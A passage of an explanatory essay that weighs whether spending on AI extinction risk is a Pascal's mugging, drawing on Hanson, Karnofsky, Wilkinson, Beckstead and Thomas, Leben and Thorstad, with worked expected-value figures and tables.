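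The penalty is less of an obstacle to concern about AI than it may seem. Yudkowsky imagines that the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived could decide the fate of 10^80 future lives. The starting probability of being in such a position is about one in 10^68. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome those odds, and a person's eyes provide far more than that every second, so looking around is enough to establish that you live on Earth before any of those future lives exist.

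This evidence shows that people alive today might have a large influence, but not that a particular programme does. Its supporters still need evidence that it would work. Under Hanson's rule, they can't make up for missing evidence by claiming that more future lives are at stake.

### Adjusting unreliable estimates

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar conclusion by considering errors in estimates. Most actions do a moderate amount of good, so when a rough calculation suggests that one action does thousands of times more good than the others, the calculation is often more likely to be wrong than right. Karnofsky therefore recommends combining the calculation with what we already know about similar actions, and giving it less weight when it is less reliable.

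Suppose that the cost-effectiveness of programmes typically varies by a factor of ten either way, and that a calculation puts one programme at 10,000 times the average, or four orders of magnitude above it. If both the variation and the error follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best estimate in orders of magnitude is:

4 ÷ (1 + e²)

Here e is the typical error in the calculation, also in orders of magnitude.

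| Typical error | Best estimate after adjustment |
| --- | --- |
| a factor of 3 (e = 0.5) | about 1,600 times the average |
| a factor of 10 (e = 1) | 100 times |
| a factor of 1,000 (e = 3) | 2.5 times |

The adjustment applies to the value of an action, so it doesn't change the 1 per cent probability of an explosion. It does affect the case for the billion-dollar programme, because the estimated cost per life depended on a guess about how much of the risk the programme would remove. Studies of how well the measures work could therefore strengthen that case more than a larger estimate of the stakes would.

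Karnofsky accepted that a charity working on existential risk could be a good one if it made a strong case for its own effect. He objected to charities that rely on the claim that even a tiny chance of success would justify supporting them.

### Accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers accept what expected-value reasoning implies, even when the probabilities are tiny. Fanaticism is the view that a guaranteed good outcome is always worse than a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one. Harris, in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, gives the example of a donor who can give £1,500 to one of two charities. The first provides mosquito nets and would very likely save a life with the money. The second wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue far into the future, which is probably physically impossible. A fanatic gives the money to the second charity if the simulations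 would be valuable enough.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger results than accepting it. We would have to turn down trades that look clearly attractive. Our choices could also depend on remote events we can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds fanaticism highly plausible by comparison.

A fanatic would support action on AI at any of the probabilities discussed here if the stakes were large enough. But this is an awkward defence of AI safety, because the same reasoning applies to every other remote possibility. If the brain simulations were a billion times less likely to succeed but had a payoff a trillion times larger, the fanatic would have to fund them first.

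### A choice between bad options

Beckstead and Thomas show that every response has some strange result. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. He keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and lower the chance of getting them by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

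There are three ways to respond:

- Accept all the trades. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse a trade at some point, even though it offers an enormous gain for a tiny increase in risk. They call this timidity.
- Accept that each ticket is better than the last but deny that the final one is better than the first. This means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

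Reckless people face Pascal's wager again, because they have to prefer a tiny chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Timid people have to make choices that look just as wrong. For example, suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer can make it save ten times as many, except that in one success out of every hundred it will save 999 instead. This is clearly an improvement. The engineer then repeats the change, each time multiplying the usual number saved by ten and lowering the number saved in the rare bad case by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that the original machine was at least as good as the final one.

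The chance on the devil's ticket falls to 1 per cent after about 4,600 trades, one in a million after about 13,800 and one in a trillion after about 27,600. No single trade obviously separates a sensible risk from an absurd one. But the responses lead to the same answer on many practical questions. The table shows whether each would support spending $1 billion on a measure with a given chance of preventing extinction, valuing each life at the usual $10 million.

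| Response | 1 per cent | One in a million | One in a trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore chances below one in a billion | yes | yes | no |
| Limit the possible loss to 80 billion lives | yes | yes, at $12,500 per life | no, at $12.5 billion per life |
| Doubt claims of vast influence | yes, with evidence that the measure works | yes, with such evidence | no, because claiming more future lives doesn't help |
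| Adjust unreliable estimates | yes, unless the estimate is little more than a guess | only if the estimate is fairly reliable | no, unless the estimate is extremely reliable |
| Accept fanaticism and count 10^16 future lives | yes | yes | yes, at $100,000 per life, unless a longer shot offers more |

The dispute over Pascal's mugging matters most in the last column. If measures have a 1 per cent chance of working, people on either side can support the same ones, and this is mostly true at one in a million too. They would disagree more about whether the measures really have that chance.

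### When caution is also dangerous

Slowing AI down may also carry a small risk of vast losses. Leben suggests that humanity might die out because it failed to build a superintelligent AI that could have protected it from some other threat, and he thinks this is plausible enough to count. Building AI and not building it would then both risk infinite losses. He says these cancel out, so the ordinary benefits of AI decide the matter in favour of building it.

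It doesn't follow that the infinite losses cancel, because subtracting one infinity from another gives no definite answer. If the losses are finite, they cancel only when they are equally probable. Suppose a long pause lowers the chance of extinction through AI by three in a million, but adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction through a pandemic that AI could have stopped. The pause then lowers the total risk by two in a million. If it raised the pandemic risk by five in a million, it would do more harm than good.

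When two options each risk a disaster that would destroy the same future, counting more future lives makes the choice more important but doesn't show which option is better. If the probabilities on both sides are tiny and come from guesswork, it may be unclear whether a measure helps at all. A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* says that most people who work on AI safety think some respected projects in their field make a disaster more likely, but they disagree about which ones.

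Delaying progress also does harm, even if it causes no new disasters. On Bostrom's reasoning about a billion-year future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth a delay of up to 1,000 years, but one in a trillion is worth only about nine hours. A precaution that lowers the risk by one in a trillion therefore isn't worth a day's delay, however many future lives are at stake.

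### Later risks

Thorstad argues that the astronomical estimates exaggerate the value of reducing risk now. Preventing extinction this century saves the rest of the future only if nothing else destroys it later.

Suppose every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries on average, counting this one (1 ÷ 0.2). Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds 0.01 × 5 centuries, or five years, compared with 10 million years on Bostrom's reasoning. Removing all of this century's risk adds 0.2 × 5, or one century. This last result is the same whatever the size of the risk. At 1 per cent, humanity could expect 100 centuries if it survived this one, and removing this century's risk would add 0.01 × 100, again one century.

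If 10 billion people live in each century, the five centuries contain 50 billion lives. With a one-in-a-million chance of success, the billion-dollar programme then saves an expected 50,000 lives at $20,000 each. It would still meet the $10 million standard at a chance of one in 500 million, but not at one in 100 trillion. So Thorstad's objection undermines the claim that almost any probability is enough, but the programme still looks worthwhile.

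One reply is that the present danger is unusual and later centuries will be much safer. If the risk fell to one in 100,000 per century after this one, reducing the present risk by one percentage point would add about 100,000 years to humanity's expected future. But the risk has to fall soon as well as steeply. If it stayed at 20 per cent per century for the next ten centuries, humanity would have only an 11 per cent chance of reaching the safe period, and the benefit would shrink by nearly 90 per cent.

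Supporters of AI safety could answer that a safe superintelligence would reduce the later risks, for example by preventing pandemics. If so, surviving the arrival of AI would be worth a great deal. Delay would also be more harmful, because humanity would remain exposed to the other risks until such an AI arrived. A simpler reply is that extinction would kill everyone alive today, whatever later centuries are like, and that the estimate of $125,000 per life included only those people.

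### Pascalian arguments and ordinary ones

The clearest Pascalian version of the argument is that the future could contain so many lives that even the smallest chance of an explosion justifies action. Like the mugger, someone who argues this way can answer every doubt about the probability by naming a larger number. Calling the loss infinite has the same effect. Both versions also support precautions against any other imaginable disaster, including disasters caused by the precautions.

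Arguing for reporting rules or emergency plans because an explosion has a 1 per cent chance of happening is ordinary risk management. The argument depends on how likely the danger is, whether the measures would help and what they would cost, and evidence on any of these could change the conclusion. It holds even if only people now alive are counted.

A programme with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction can be ordinary too, provided there is some evidence for that figure. Its supporters should be willing to give it up if the evidence turns against it. If only people now alive count, a billion dollars is worth spending on a chance of one in 80 million or better, which works out at $10 million or less per expected life saved. At one in a billion, the cost would rise to $125 million per life, and the money would do more good elsewhere.
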